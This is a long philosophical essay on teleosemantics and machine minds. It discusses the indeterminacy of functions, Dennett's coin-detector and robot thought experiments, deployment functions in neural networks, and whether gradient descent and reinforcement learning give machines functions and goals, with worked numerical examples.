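Success semantics, a rival to Papineau's account of belief, goes back to Frank Ramsey. Like Papineau's account, it identifies a belief's truth condition with the condition under which the resulting actions satisfy the believer's desires, but it does not require those desires to have biological functions. Papineau's account of belief therefore supports the teleological constraint only if desires, or the ends of simpler systems, need normal functions to have contents.

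### How much remains indeterminate

In 1990 Fodor argued that functions cannot settle what the frog represents. He assumed, unrealistically, that all flies and only flies in the frog's habitat are small, dark and moving. In that habitat, snapping at flies helped frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, so we can describe the detector's function either way. Functions don't explain what the detector represents if the answer depends on which description we choose.

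Defenders usually first reply that selection for an effect is not selection for whatever accompanies it. Even if all the frog's prey were flies, their belonging to a particular order of insects did nothing to nourish frogs, just as the heart's thumping did nothing to spread hearts. Fodor answered that some properties cannot be separated, such as having three sides and having three angles. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one reply is that two properties that never differ in what they cause may be a single property that we think of in two ways.

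Neander described a problem that this leaves unsolved. Like the heart, the frog's detector spread because of several effects, each leading to the next. It responded to small dark things, which helped the frog catch them, and this fed the frog.

Papineau replies with Neander's idea of a specific function. When we analyse a system into its parts, a part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have. The heart's specific function is to pump rather than to deliver oxygen, because a failure to deliver oxygen might be the fault of the lungs. Similarly, if a frog catches an insect but cannot swallow it, the prey-catching system has not failed. Papineau concludes that this system's specific function is to catch flying insects, and that the signal means there is a flying insect in a certain direction. He had earlier thought the signal's content was indeterminate.

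His rule gives a good reason not to interpret the signal as meaning "stomach filler" or "source of nutrients", but it is less successful in excluding "small, dark, moving thing". Papineau points out that a frog gains nothing by catching dirt, but it also gains nothing by catching an insect it cannot digest. If the prey-catching system is not at fault when the insect is indigestible, a defender of Neander can say it is not at fault when the frog catches dirt. Papineau thinks Neander goes wrong by assuming that a healthy trait cannot malfunction merely because its environment is unhelpful. The frog's history of selection does not resolve their disagreement about what counts as a failure of the visual system.

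Nicholas Agar combines the proposed contents into "small, dark, moving frog food", while Manolo Martínez argues for something like "fly", because the natural kind explains why the other properties occur together. Daniel Dennett and Karl Bergman accept that the content is indeterminate. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to vagueness and argues that it does not spread to human beliefs.

Bergman's view seems the most reasonable for frogs. All the candidates make the signal true when an edible fly goes past and false when nothing does. They differ on specks of dirt and other unusual cases, but none of them makes the signal about something unrelated to prey. This much indeterminacy does not undermine teleosemantics, though it means a simple system's functions may not determine exactly what it represents.

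There is probably less indeterminacy where a state has many uses. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which have a mutation that puts them in a certain state in response to red and makes them like being in it. They climb hills at dawn to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf about, even though a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to see a red flag. Pietroski thinks the state obviously means "red". Papineau replies that this seems obvious only because we imagine the kimu with general-purpose vision. If the same state also helped them find apples and avoid blood, redness could be the only condition that made all these activities succeed, and the state would mean "red". But if the state only kept them away from snorf, "no snorf" would be a natural reading.

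Frogs seem to lack this kind of general-purpose system. Papineau cites evidence that they use separate visual channels to catch prey, avoid obstacles and escape looming threats, and that damage can remove one ability while sparing the others. People use the same belief to pursue many different desires, which narrows down what the belief can mean. But on Papineau's account the belief can be only as definite as the desires, and philosophers still disagree about whether specific functions are enough to make desires definite.

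### Whether teleosemantics presupposes representation

A newer objection concerns how representation begins. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, a preprint prompted partly by the rise of language models, distinguishes what a representation is about from how any physical system first came to have representations. Wu accepts that teleosemantics addresses the first question and that natural selection does not itself involve representation. But on teleosemantic theories, a state has content only if it belongs to a system organized to use it in the right way. Wu argues that a system that uses its states as guides to the world already represents the world, so the theory assumes what it needs to explain. Pointing to the system's ancestors only raises the same question about them.

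The best reply is that the user of a representation does not have to understand it. Millikan does not seem to require users to be cognitive systems, and in the frog the user is a set of mechanisms that move the head and tongue. Papineau discusses a similar regress. If a sentence has meaning because people interpret it in thought, and their thoughts have meaning only because further thoughts interpret them, the explanation never ends. He stops the regress by treating the most basic kind of interpretation as action. A monkey that looks up when it hears a call has interpreted the call as meaning "eagle", even if it has no thoughts about eagles.

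We can describe how such a system might begin without mentioning representation. Suppose that in some early animal a nerve cell happened to fire when a small shadow passed, and the firing happened to make a muscle twitch. Nothing in the animal represented food yet, but the shadow was often cast by food and the twitch sometimes caught it, so animals with this connection left more offspring. After enough generations, the connection existed because the firing had coincided with food, and from then on a firing with no food present was an error. The effect came before the function, as it did with the first vessel that happened to squeeze blood along. This account seems to meet Wu's main condition on an adequate theory, that its description of the earlier stage should not presuppose representation.

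Wu could answer that real representation requires a use that is sensitive to content, and that the muscle responds only to the nerve's firing, not to what the firing is about. But human muscles and nerve cells also respond only to physical signals. On a teleosemantic view, the use is sensitive to content because past matches between the signal and the world explain why the connection exists.

Wu also requires that the system's own organization, and not just an outside observer, register a misrepresentation as a failure. The early animal's history sets a standard that does not depend on an observer, but the animal need not register that it has fallen short. If representation requires registering errors, the nerve cell story explains only a forerunner of representation, and defenders of teleosemantics must also explain how animals came to detect and correct their own mistakes. Selection could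 explain that step too, since an animal that notices an error can stop wasting effort on it.

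## How to tell normal function from attributed function

The functions that teleosemantics relies on must not depend on what anyone thinks or intends. Hearts meet this condition, since they had the function of pumping blood long before anyone knew what they did. Machines are harder to judge because people design, use and analyse them, and each of these gives people grounds for saying what a machine is for. An attributed function is one that a thing has only because a designer, user or observer assigns it. Thermostats and chess programs plainly have attributed functions, and the argument against machine minds rests on the assumption that they have no others.

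### Four ways to say what a part is for

A laptop's cooling fan can have a function in four senses. An engineer explaining why the laptop hums may say the fan's function is to set the pitch of the hum. The designer put the fan there to cool the processor. The owner may use its warm air to dry her gloves. The fan also has a function that comes from its history, since manufacturers kept copying its design after earlier fans of that design kept computers cool. Two questions help tell these functions apart.

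| Source of the function | What the fan is for | Would the function remain if nobody described or used the laptop? | Could the fan fail at it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An observer's analysis | Setting the pitch of the hum | The fan would still affect the hum whenever it ran, but nothing would make this effect its function | No, because a fan that makes no sound has no role in the hum |
| A designer's intention | Cooling the processor | Yes, because the designer did intend it | Yes |
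| A user's purpose | Drying gloves | No | Yes |
| The fan's own history | Cooling the processor | Yes | Yes |

The engineer is describing a role function, a part's contribution to a capacity that an analyst has picked out, following Cummins's method. Cummins counts only contributions of explanatory interest, because otherwise almost every effect would qualify. Winning (2020), in *Internal perspectivalism*, argues that this creates a dilemma. If "interest" means whatever scientists happen to find interesting, then what counts as a function depends on their intuitions, when the theory was supposed to settle it. If it means something more objective, the theory has to define it precisely enough to give definite answers. Winning also cites an objection from John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter, that the parts of organisms would have had their functions even if we had never existed to take an interest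 in them. This is a good reason not to base minds on role functions, but they are still useful, for example to someone who wants a quieter laptop and needs to know what the fan contributes to the noise.

John Searle argued in 1995 that all functions are relative to observers, even those of hearts. Hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks, but on his view pumping is their function only for someone who already values survival. If we cared most about glorifying God with thumping noises, he wrote, the heart's function would be to thump. He thought that defenders of natural functions must either define functions by causes alone, which makes them causes like any others, or define them by values, which makes them depend on whoever holds the values.

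Selected-effects theorists define function in terms of causes. Searle is right that a history of selection doesn't give anyone a reason to want hearts to pump, but teleosemantics needs only a distinction between success and failure, which that history provides.

The table gives the same answers for the designer's intention and the fan's history, so to separate them we need to ask whether the part could have had this function if nobody had ever intended it to. People's choices can help cause a selection process without determining which function results. Suppose a breeder always breeds from the dogs that catch the most rats. She believes these dogs are the bravest, but in fact they have the keenest noses. After many generations, the dogs' sense of smell has the function of finding rats, though she never meant to improve it. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* mentions roses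 and other domesticated organisms as hard to classify as either biological or artificial. But the breeder's dogs show that a function can be normal even when people helped to produce it, as long as their thoughts don't determine what the function is. The same would be true of a fan if its makers kept whichever blades cooled best without knowing why.

### Functions that nothing has ever performed

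Artifacts can have functions that they never perform. Artiga gives the example of the nazar, an eye-shaped amulet that people wear to protect themselves from the evil eye. That is its function, even though no nazar has ever performed it, because there is no evil eye. When Ali Razeghi claimed in 2013 to have invented a time machine, newspapers doubted that it worked but generally accepted that he had built a device whose function was time travel. Even an ordinary invention may have a function before it can perform it. A prototype zipper, for example, may be supposed to join two edges but not yet do so.

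If things of a certain kind have the function of doing F but none has ever done F, the function must come from someone's intention, because selection can favour only effects that have occurred. Programmers can name a component whatever they like. Labelling part of a program "goal selector" may give it the function of selecting goals, but the component would have that function even if it did nothing. The function is therefore no evidence that the program has goals.

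People cannot give just anything a function by intending it to have one. Artiga imagines deciding in his living room that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest. The tower does not acquire a new function, because he has no control over it. But he interprets control broadly and thinks deliberately leaving something alone can be enough. If he leaves certain plants growing in his garden because his neighbour is allergic to them, they have the function of annoying the neighbour.

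Artifacts can also have functions that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a group's identity, and the group may go on making totem poles for that reason, without anyone realizing it. Artiga concludes that in the clearest cases of artifact function, someone intends the thing to do F, and people have reproduced things of that type partly because they did F. Hammers meet both conditions, amulets only the first and totem poles only the second. He thinks meeting either one is enough for a marginal kind of function. The teleological constraint requires a function closer to the totem pole's than to the amulet's. But reproduction in Artiga's sense does not require competing variants, so it is a weaker condition than selection.

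### The coin detector that moved to Panama

Daniel Dennett devised two thought experiments to undermine the distinction between the functions of machines and our own. The first concerns the "two-bitser", his name for the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters and rejects other objects. A quarter normally puts the device into a physical state that Dennett calls Q. The device can make mistakes, either by going into Q when someone inserts a slug, a worthless disc of the right size and weight, or by rejecting a genuine quarter. But these are mistakes only because the people who design, own and use the device want it to detect quarters. Nothing in the device's physics makes it a quarter detector that slugs can fool rather than a detector of quarters or slugs.

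Someone then ships the device to Panama. The Panamanian quarter-balboa has a different design, but the coins minted between 1966 and 1984 had the same weight, thickness, diameter and material as American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device therefore accepts them. In Panama these acceptances count as correct, and an American quarter counts as a slug. The device's internal workings have not changed, and they are no different from those of a detector that the Panamanian government ordered for its own coins.

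Dennett thinks that what state Q means the first time a quarter-balboa goes in depends on why the device is there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it correctly detects one on its first day. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though local people may soon notice that it is useful and start using it. Dennett then adds a counter that still shows more than a million acceptances from the device's time in the United States, and asks whether this memory would change our verdict. He thinks no hidden fact could settle such questions.

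Dennett says the franchise holder literally selects the device, but this is not yet the kind of selection that creates normal functions. On the first day, no earlier success at accepting quarter-balboas explains why the device is there. Its new function comes from what the franchise holder expects it to do. If the franchise holder then spent years copying the devices that accepted the most quarter-balboas and scrapping the rest, later devices would also have that function because of their history.

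Jerry Fodor, Searle and Dretske could accept nearly all of this about coin detectors. They believed that artifacts have only derived intentionality, meaning that an artifact's states are about things only because ours are, while ours are about things in their own right. Dennett illustrates the contrast with a man called Jones, who looks at a horse and thinks he sees one. Someone then takes Jones to a planet with no horses, only identical-looking animals called schmorses. When Jones sees a schmorse, his thought is either a mistaken belief about a horse or a correct belief about a schmorse. Dennett's opponents think there must be a fact about which it is, or perhaps that Jones has neither belief. Dennett thinks the question about Jones may have no more of a factual answer than the question about the coin detector.

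### The robot that keeps a sleeper alive

In Dennett's second case, a person wants to experience the 25th century and can survive that long only by lying unconscious in a hibernation capsule until 2401. The capsule needs protection and energy for more than 400 years, and the sleeper's distant descendants may not want to provide them. A fixed installation couldn't move if someone decided to build a motorway through it. So the sleeper designs a giant robot that carries the capsule, moves away from danger and finds its own energy.

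The sleeper cannot give the robot instructions along the way, so the robot must make its own plans as circumstances change. It needs something like vision, and it must anticipate dangers and learn from errors. If other people have the same idea, it will have to compete with their robots for energy and water and work out when to cooperate. It will also need to monitor and report its own internal states. It will form secondary goals, some of which may lead it into projects that last a century. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission and sacrifice itself.

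If artifacts have only derived intentionality, this robot does not really plan or decide anything, because its only purpose is the one its designer gave it. Dennett replies that the same reasoning would make our intentionality derived too. Borrowing Richard Dawkins's description of organisms as "survival machines" for their genes, he says that evolution built us to carry genes into the future, so we were built for their benefit much as the robot was built for the sleeper's. He concludes that we have no special authority over what our own thoughts mean, and that where the evidence supports more than one interpretation of a function, no further fact determines which is right.

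The case does show that something can have a mind even if it originated in something else's needs. But the argument uses "derived" in two senses. The robot's functions derive from a designer who already had thoughts about capsules and survival, while ours derive from natural selection, which, as Dennett himself emphasizes, involves no representation at all. Winning also notes that natural selection has no standard of its own by which to pick winners, since organisms simply succeed or fail. Our functions therefore derive from selection without depending on anyone's intentions, so they are still normal functions and not attributed ones.

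A new owner also can't change our functions as easily as the franchise holder changes the coin detector's. Miners used to take canaries underground because carbon monoxide affected the birds before it affected people. The miners gave the bird's collapse the function of warning them. But no canary's ancestors benefited from collapsing, and the miners' purpose did not change what the bird's perceptions were about. Similarly, someone could capture Jones and use him as a schmorse detector without changing the content of his thoughts. A system with normal functions keeps them when it acquires a user. The coin detector's function changes easily because it has only the functions people give it.

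Dennett reports that Dretske gave a different reply in their correspondence. Dretske thought engineers could build an artifact that acquired original intentionality, but not one that had it when it was first built. On the robot's first day, its states would have only the functions its engineers assigned. After it had learned from its surroundings for days or years, some states might have functions of their own. Fodor objected that Dretske needed a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and that any such line would be arbitrary. That seems to be a problem of vagueness, which the selected-effects account faces too.

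Dennett's claim about indeterminacy is harder to answer. Winning describes mice whose hearing has become sensitive to one band of frequencies because the hawks that hunt them are noisy in that band. A mutation then makes some hawks almost silent in it, and a mouse fails to hear one coming. Its hearing has malfunctioned if its function is to detect hawks, but not if its function is to detect predators that are noisy in that band. Winning argues that the history of selection alone does not determine which description to use. He proposes that a biological system has its own standard of proper functioning if it enforces one internally, which even organisms without nervous systems can do. A coin detector rejects most slugs but does not enforce such a standard, because nothing in it registers that it has wrongly accepted one. But indeterminacy about the exact function of a mouse's hearing does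 not make that function depend on an interpreter. Every candidate function comes from the mice's history, and moving the mice to Panama would not change what their hearing is for.

### Functions inherited from a producer

Millikan's derived functions don't fit neatly on either side of this dispute, because they allow new things to have functions without their own history of selection. Her account starts with relational functions. A chameleon's skin has the function of matching whatever the animal is sitting on, assuming that its colour changes are for camouflage. When the chameleon sits on a green leaf, its skin has the more specific, derived function of turning green. The skin could even have the function of producing a shade that no chameleon had ever produced.

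The things that such a mechanism makes can then inherit functions from it. In Roloff's reconstruction, a product D roughly has F as a derived function if:

1. the mechanism that produced D has the function of producing it and also the function F,
2. the mechanism performs F by first producing D, and
3. it produced D in more or less the way in which it normally does so.

For example, the mechanism that produces a honey bee's dance has the function of sending other bees to nectar, which it does by producing a dance. If the nectar is to the southeast, the dance inherits the function of sending them southeast. The dance inherits only functions that the mechanism performs by producing it, not unrelated ones. Roloff thinks human concepts can get their functions in a similar way. When someone first hears about democracy, a mechanism for forming concepts produces one whose function is to collect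 and store information about democracies, though democracy played no part in the mechanism's evolution.

Garson objects that this repair is awkward because Millikan first denies direct functions to things that are not copies, then gives them functions of a lower rank. Roloff replies that the theory adds nothing new. If a skin has the function of matching its background, and its background is green, then its function at that moment is to be green. This reply is convincing for chameleons and bees, but Roloff also accepts that a product inherits no function from a producer that has none.

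Millikan treats tools similarly. A designer's intention, like a desire, has the function of bringing about its own fulfilment. If she builds a thermostat to keep a room warm, the thermostat inherits the function of keeping the room warm from her intention. It keeps this function after she dies, and it can fail to perform it. But the function is attributed, because it comes from what she intended, whereas the bee's dance has a normal function. If the thermostat's states are about temperature only because of this attributed function, they are about temperature only because some of her thoughts were.

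### Parts of a network that nobody understands

Engineers write a thermostat's program and know what each part is for, but a neural network's internal workings come from training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, Hurshman (2024) argued that the components of opaque networks therefore have no functions that derive from intentions. To intend a part to do something, engineers would need beliefs about what it does, and they have none about most parts of such networks.

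The conference paper replies with an account of what it calls deployment functions. A whole AI system has the deployment function of doing G if people design, deploy or use it to do G. A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to G by doing F, even if nobody knows that the component exists. The paper compares networks with the concrete that ancient Romans used in seawater, which is unusually durable because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have known about these structures, but they wanted the concrete to last, and the minerals made it last by forming the plates, so forming them was the minerals' function.

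To see how this differs from basing functions on training, suppose engineers train a network to predict the next word in product reviews. One component becomes active when the writer is dissatisfied. Training strengthened it because dissatisfied writers tend to go on to use words like "refund" and "broken", so the component made the predictions more accurate. A company then uses the network, without training it further, to pick out urgent emails from customers. The component is useful for this because angry customers often have urgent problems.

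One customer writes politely that her new heater smells of gas, and the component stays inactive. It has worked correctly if its function comes from training, since the rest of her email contains none of the words it helped to predict, but it has failed if its function comes from deployment, since her email is urgent. Another customer writes that his parcel arrived safely and pastes in a furious film review, and the component becomes active. It has now performed the training function correctly by helping to predict the furious words that follow, but failed at the deployment function because the email isn't urgent.

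Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), defend the first way of judging the component, arguing that the function of a pattern of weights is the role it played in minimizing loss, the measure of error that training reduces. On Hurshman's view, no one's intention gives the component a function, because neither the engineers nor the company knows what it does. So the company's system has failed to do what the company wants, but the component has not failed at anything anyone intended it to do. On the deployment account, the component has misrepresented the email about the heater as not urgent.

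Choosing training as the source would not settle what the component represents, because several descriptions fit what training favoured. It might represent the writer's mood or only which words are likely to come next. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, applies Millikan's theory to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in many networks. He concludes that they describe the contexts in which words appear. On this view, the embedding for "grapefruit" is about how people use the word. If a shop used the same embedding to sort its stock, it could be about fruit on the deployment account.

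The conference paper defends deployment functions as suited to research on the inner workings of AI systems. Researchers want to know how components contribute to the tasks people now use a system for, so that they can predict and prevent failures. This is a good reason for the company's engineers to say that the component missed an urgent email, but a weaker reason to think that the network believed the email was not urgent. If two companies used the output of the same run of the network for different purposes, the component's activity could be correct for one and mistaken for the other. That is no problem for functions that depend on use, but it would be strange for a belief to become false because a second company started reading the output.

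The account also has trouble with broken components. According to the paper, deployment functions, unlike role functions, allow for malfunction, because the whole system is supposed to do something and a component malfunctions if it does not make its characteristic contribution. But a component has the deployment function of doing F only if it contributes by doing F, and a component that no longer does F no longer contributes in that way. A "characteristic" contribution must therefore be one that the component made on other occasions, or that similar components make. This works well for a component that usually helps to sort emails but fails on the one about the heater. It works less well for a component that has never done its job. If a company sells a network as a lie detector, but the network has never detected a lie, it has the deployment function of detecting lies even though none of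 its components has a function in detecting them.

### Whether intended functions are circular

If functions came only from intentions, a theory that based minds on functions would be circular. Koons and Pruss, in *Must Functionalists Be Aristotelians?*, consider the proposal that a thing is supposed to produce an effect if and only if its makers or users intend it to. They accept this for hammers, but as part of a general theory of mind it implies that everything with a mind is an artifact. The makers and users would need minds too, and those minds would depend on the intentions of earlier makers and users. Whether this chain went back forever or formed a circle, no mind in it would have any content to pass on.

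Koons and Pruss raise the same problem for rules that come from a community, where what something is supposed to do depends on its role in a shared practice, as with a player in a game. Such a practice exists only because the participants have beliefs and intentions about what others will do, so it cannot be the source of all beliefs and intentions. They add that sharks surely have mental lives but take part in no such practices.

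The argument depends on three claims:

1. Every mind depends on functions.
2. Every function depends on someone's intention.
3. Every intention belongs to a mind.

Together these claims lead to a regress or a circle. But someone who thinks that only machines' functions depend on intentions rejects the second claim. The email network would then depend on the intentions of the people who use it, their intentions would depend on the functions of their brains, and those functions would come from natural selection or learning. The series ends after a few steps. It can include machines that design other machines, as long as it eventually reaches a mind whose functions do not depend on anyone's intentions. Two machines that had only the functions they assigned to each other would have none. Koons and Pruss would not accept evolution as the end of the series, partly because they think it makes minds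 depend on remote facts. That objection is separate from the charge of circularity and belongs to the section on whether a mind needs the right history.

A theorist who avoids the circle in this way must explain why functions from such different sources should both give rise to beliefs. Koons and Pruss are concerned with a universal theory, on which having a mind is the same thing in every case. Millikan can offer some unity, since she traces the functions of both thermostats and brains back to selection, though the thermostat's functions come through a designer. A theorist who simply adds users' purposes to a list of sources can offer less unity.

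Dretske argued that if a machine's symbols have meaning only because of our purposes, their meaning is irrelevant to what the machine does with them. The coin detector behaves the same way in Panama as it did in the United States, and the component responds to the email about the heater in the same way whatever the company wants it to do. What people believe, by contrast, is supposed to help explain what they do. A history of training has at least some advantage here, because it explains why the component is connected to the rest of the network as it is, while the company's later purpose does not. That could change if the company kept adjusting the network according to how well it picked out urgent emails. The company's purpose would then determine the adjustments, but the component's success with earlier emails would help explain why it was still there.

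## Whether training gives a machine functions and goals

Training is the kind of history most likely to make premise 3 of the argument against machine minds false. Whether it does depends largely on how closely it resembles natural selection. Even if training gives a network's parts normal functions, the network may have no goals, just as a heart has a function but no goals.

### How gradient descent works

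Before gradient descent begins, engineers set the network's weights at random. A computer then repeats four steps, often millions of times:

1. It gives the network an input and records the output.
2. It calculates the loss, which measures how far the output is from the correct one.
3. It calculates, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight were slightly larger.
4. It moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

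The rule for the last step is

w ← w − η × ∂L/∂w

where w is a weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the slope calculated in step 3, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight. The correct output for an input of 2 is 6, so the weight should be 3. The loss is the square of the error. If the weight starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. The next update raises the weight to 2.28 and reduces the loss to about 2.07. Further updates bring the weight closer to 3, where the slope is zero and the weight stops changing.

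### How far this resembles selection

Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that training is a form of artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce error tend to stay, much as traits that improve fitness do. They admit one "crucial disanalogy", since mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. They don't think this matters to teleosemantics, because both processes create a difference between normal and abnormal performance.

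Selection does not need random variation. Suppose a chemical in a lake made helpful mutations more common among its fish. The fish would adapt faster, but their improved gills would still have the function of taking in oxygen, because fish with better gills would have left more offspring than the rest.

Another difference is that a new kind of gill spreads in the lake only after it has worked, whereas the weight in the one-weight network moved to 1.8 before the network had produced any output with that weight. The computer calculated from the slope at 1 that a larger weight would do better. So nothing the weight did at 1.8 explains how it came to be 1.8.

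But the weight's effects do explain why it stays at 3. If something nudged it to 3.1, the next update would push it back towards 3, and if the correct output changed, the weight would change too. Natural selection likewise explains only why a trait stayed and spread after mutation produced it. On this view, a weight has a function only if it stays because changing it would increase the loss, which excludes weights that stay the same only because they have no effect on the output.

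Gradient descent meets most of the other conditions for selection fairly well. It favours some effects over others. A component that helps to predict words also warms the chip, but only the predictions affect the loss. Engineers can also rerun the process with two effects separated, which biologists usually can't do. If a network learned to recognize cows from photographs in which every cow stood on grass, they can train another one on photographs of cows on beaches. This will not always settle what the original component is for, because in the original photographs responding to grass reduced the loss as much as responding to cows did, which is Fodor's problem about flies again.

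The training data also determine which conditions are normal for a network. One trained on daylight photographs of animals has failed if it mislabels a panda in a daylight photograph, but if it mislabels a panda in an X-ray, it may be working properly in conditions it wasn't prepared for, like the mouse under water.

Although people choose the data and the loss, the resulting functions are not merely attributed, because the computer calculates the same updates whatever people mean by the labels. If the labellers had mistaken every red panda in the photographs for a giant panda, the network would have acquired the function of grouping the two together, though nobody wanted it to. Similarly, the dogs' breeder improved their sense of smell while trying to make them brave.

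### Whether one network contains rivals

Variation is the hardest condition for gradient descent to meet. Selection normally works on alternatives that exist together and do better or worse, but gradient descent adjusts a single network. Successive versions of the network do not compete, because the computer overwrites each one before the next has done anything.

Perhaps the rivals are inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as an abundant supply of variation, in which training amplifies the patterns that reduce error and weakens the others. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation for a New Design Paradigm in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that networks in practice have far more weights than they strictly need, because the surplus helps gradient descent escape mediocre solutions.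 On this view, training resembles Garson's example of the developing brain, which makes more synapses than it keeps.

Parts of a network can also affect one another's chances of persisting, as Garson requires. Suppose components A and B both respond to pandas, but A responds twice as strongly. Neither influences the output at first, and the correct output is 10. Gradient descent strengthens A's connection to the output twice as fast as B's, and A's signal is also twice as strong, so A always contributes four times as much. When the output reaches 10, A contributes 8 and B contributes 2. A's contribution removed the error that would otherwise have strengthened B's connection until B contributed all 10.

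Training only partly resembles competition, because real components often help one another and training also builds components that barely existed at the start. Kingsbury (2023), in *New challenges to the selected effects account of biological function*, discusses John Matthewson's argument that natural selection comes in degrees, while function seems not to. If Matthewson is right, selected-effects theorists already need to explain how closely a process must resemble the standard cases of selection to create functions.

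Shea's theory avoids the problem because it counts learning from feedback as a source of functions without requiring a population. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes both evolution and learning as processes that determine which dispositions survive, whether in one organism or in its descendants. Gradient descent is such a process. If it sets a weight to 3, the alternatives are nearby values that the network never had, but whose higher loss the computer could calculate.

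Millikan's theory gives less support, because a network's learning procedure comes from its programmers, not from evolution. If the network's parts inherited their functions from the purpose of that procedure, those functions would depend on what the programmers intended. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) finds it somewhat encouraging that all real forms of learning have functions, which come from either natural selection or design. For the teleological constraint, this is encouraging only when the functions come from natural selection, so a machine's normal functions would have to come from the feedback itself.

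Evolutionary algorithms raise fewer doubts. A computer might create 100 networks with slightly different weights, test them, delete the worst 90, copy the other ten with small random changes, and repeat this thousands of times. The networks vary and compete, and the later ones are copies of earlier ones that did well, so their parts would have functions even on Millikan's account of direct functions.

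An evolutionary algorithm could also bring the one-weight network to 3. Starting from 1, copies with a weight of 1.1 would do better than copies with a weight of 0.9, and their descendants would do better still. When the random changes are very small, choosing the best copies moves the weights, on average, in roughly the same direction as gradient descent. It would be surprising if the weight had a function in the network that evolved and none in an identical network trained by gradient descent. Selected-effects theorists think that identical things can have different functions, but they would need to find a relevant difference between the two histories. In both, the weight's contribution to correct outputs explains why the network still has it. Evolution tried the worse alternatives and discarded them, while gradient descent calculated that they would be worse, and that seems too small a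 difference to determine whether a part can malfunction.

### Dretske's conditions for action

Dretske thought that an action is behaviour controlled by thought, and that only a system that has learned can perform one. In Butlin's summary of his theory, an output of type B is an action if:

1. The system has internal states of some type R that correlate with a feature E of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce B when it is in R.
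3. It learns this partly because R correlates with E.

For example, a bird pecks at various things and finds that red pellets taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in front of it. Through learning, this state comes to cause pecking. Dretske holds that the state now represents red pellets, and he is willing to call it a belief.

This is how he tries to make meaning relevant to behaviour. The state causes pecking through nerves and muscles, which would work the same way whatever the state was about. But the state is connected to those nerves and muscles because it used to occur when red pellets were present. What the state is about therefore helps explain why the bird pecks.

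Dennett asked why the connection has to come from learning rather than from evolution or design. The obvious answer is that if evolution or design were enough, far too many things would count as acting. A thermostat has a state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating because someone designed it to. The scarlet gilia, a plant that Dretske discusses, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so it must have some internal state that correlates with the season. Few people would say that thought controls either of them. Dretske therefore needs some further condition, but these examples don't show that it has to be learning. Butlin agrees that more needs to be said, but grants Dretske the point in order to raise a different objection.

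His objection concerns AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. For each training photograph, AlexNet gave every category a probability, and gradient descent adjusted the network's weights to bring these probabilities closer to the correct label. Eventually, photographs of pandas produced a characteristic pattern of activity, and this pattern led AlexNet to give "panda" a high probability. Training established this connection because the pattern correlated with pandas. So AlexNet meets all three of Dretske's conditions, and giving "panda" a high probability is an action.

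Butlin thinks this is the wrong result, because AlexNet has the function of classifying photographs but isn't pursuing anything. A defender of Dretske's theory could reply that AlexNet does act, in a very minimal way, and that we are reluctant to say so because it has no body. But this would leave almost no difference between having a function that depends on learning and having a goal, and Butlin is trying to identify that difference.

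### Learning from what happens next

AlexNet was trained by supervised learning, in which the feedback after each output gives the correct answer for that input. Its outputs did not affect which photograph came next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback includes a reward, which is only a number, and the system's outputs affect its later inputs. A chess program trained this way might receive the reward for a loss only at the end of the game, and each of its moves changes the positions it faces afterwards.

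Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it leads to. To be sensitive to instrumental value, the process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole series of interactions. Butlin holds that all agents, and only agents, have goals.

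One of his main examples is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games at a human level in 2015. It received the pixels on the screen and the changes in the score, and it chose joystick moves. It used a method called Q-learning, which keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will eventually follow if the system takes action a in state s. After each action, the method calculates an error:

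R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and a′ is the action with the highest estimate in that state. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The method then corrects part of the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate sets how much.

Suppose a robot starts in a room with a door and a coin. Taking the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the trial. Opening the door gives no reward but leads to a second room with a lever. Pulling the lever gives a reward of 10 and ends the trial. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and every estimate starts at 0.

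The first time the robot opens the door, it gets no reward, and its estimate for the lever is still 0. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so its estimate for the door stays at 0. It then pulls the lever and gets a reward of 10. The error is 10 − 0 = 10, and the robot adds half of that to its estimate for the lever, which rises to 5. The second time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, and the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. Opening the door has still never produced a reward directly, but the robot now assigns it value because it leads to the lever.

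| Trips through the door | Estimate for opening the door | Estimate for pulling the lever |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
| Many | approaches 9 | approaches 10 |

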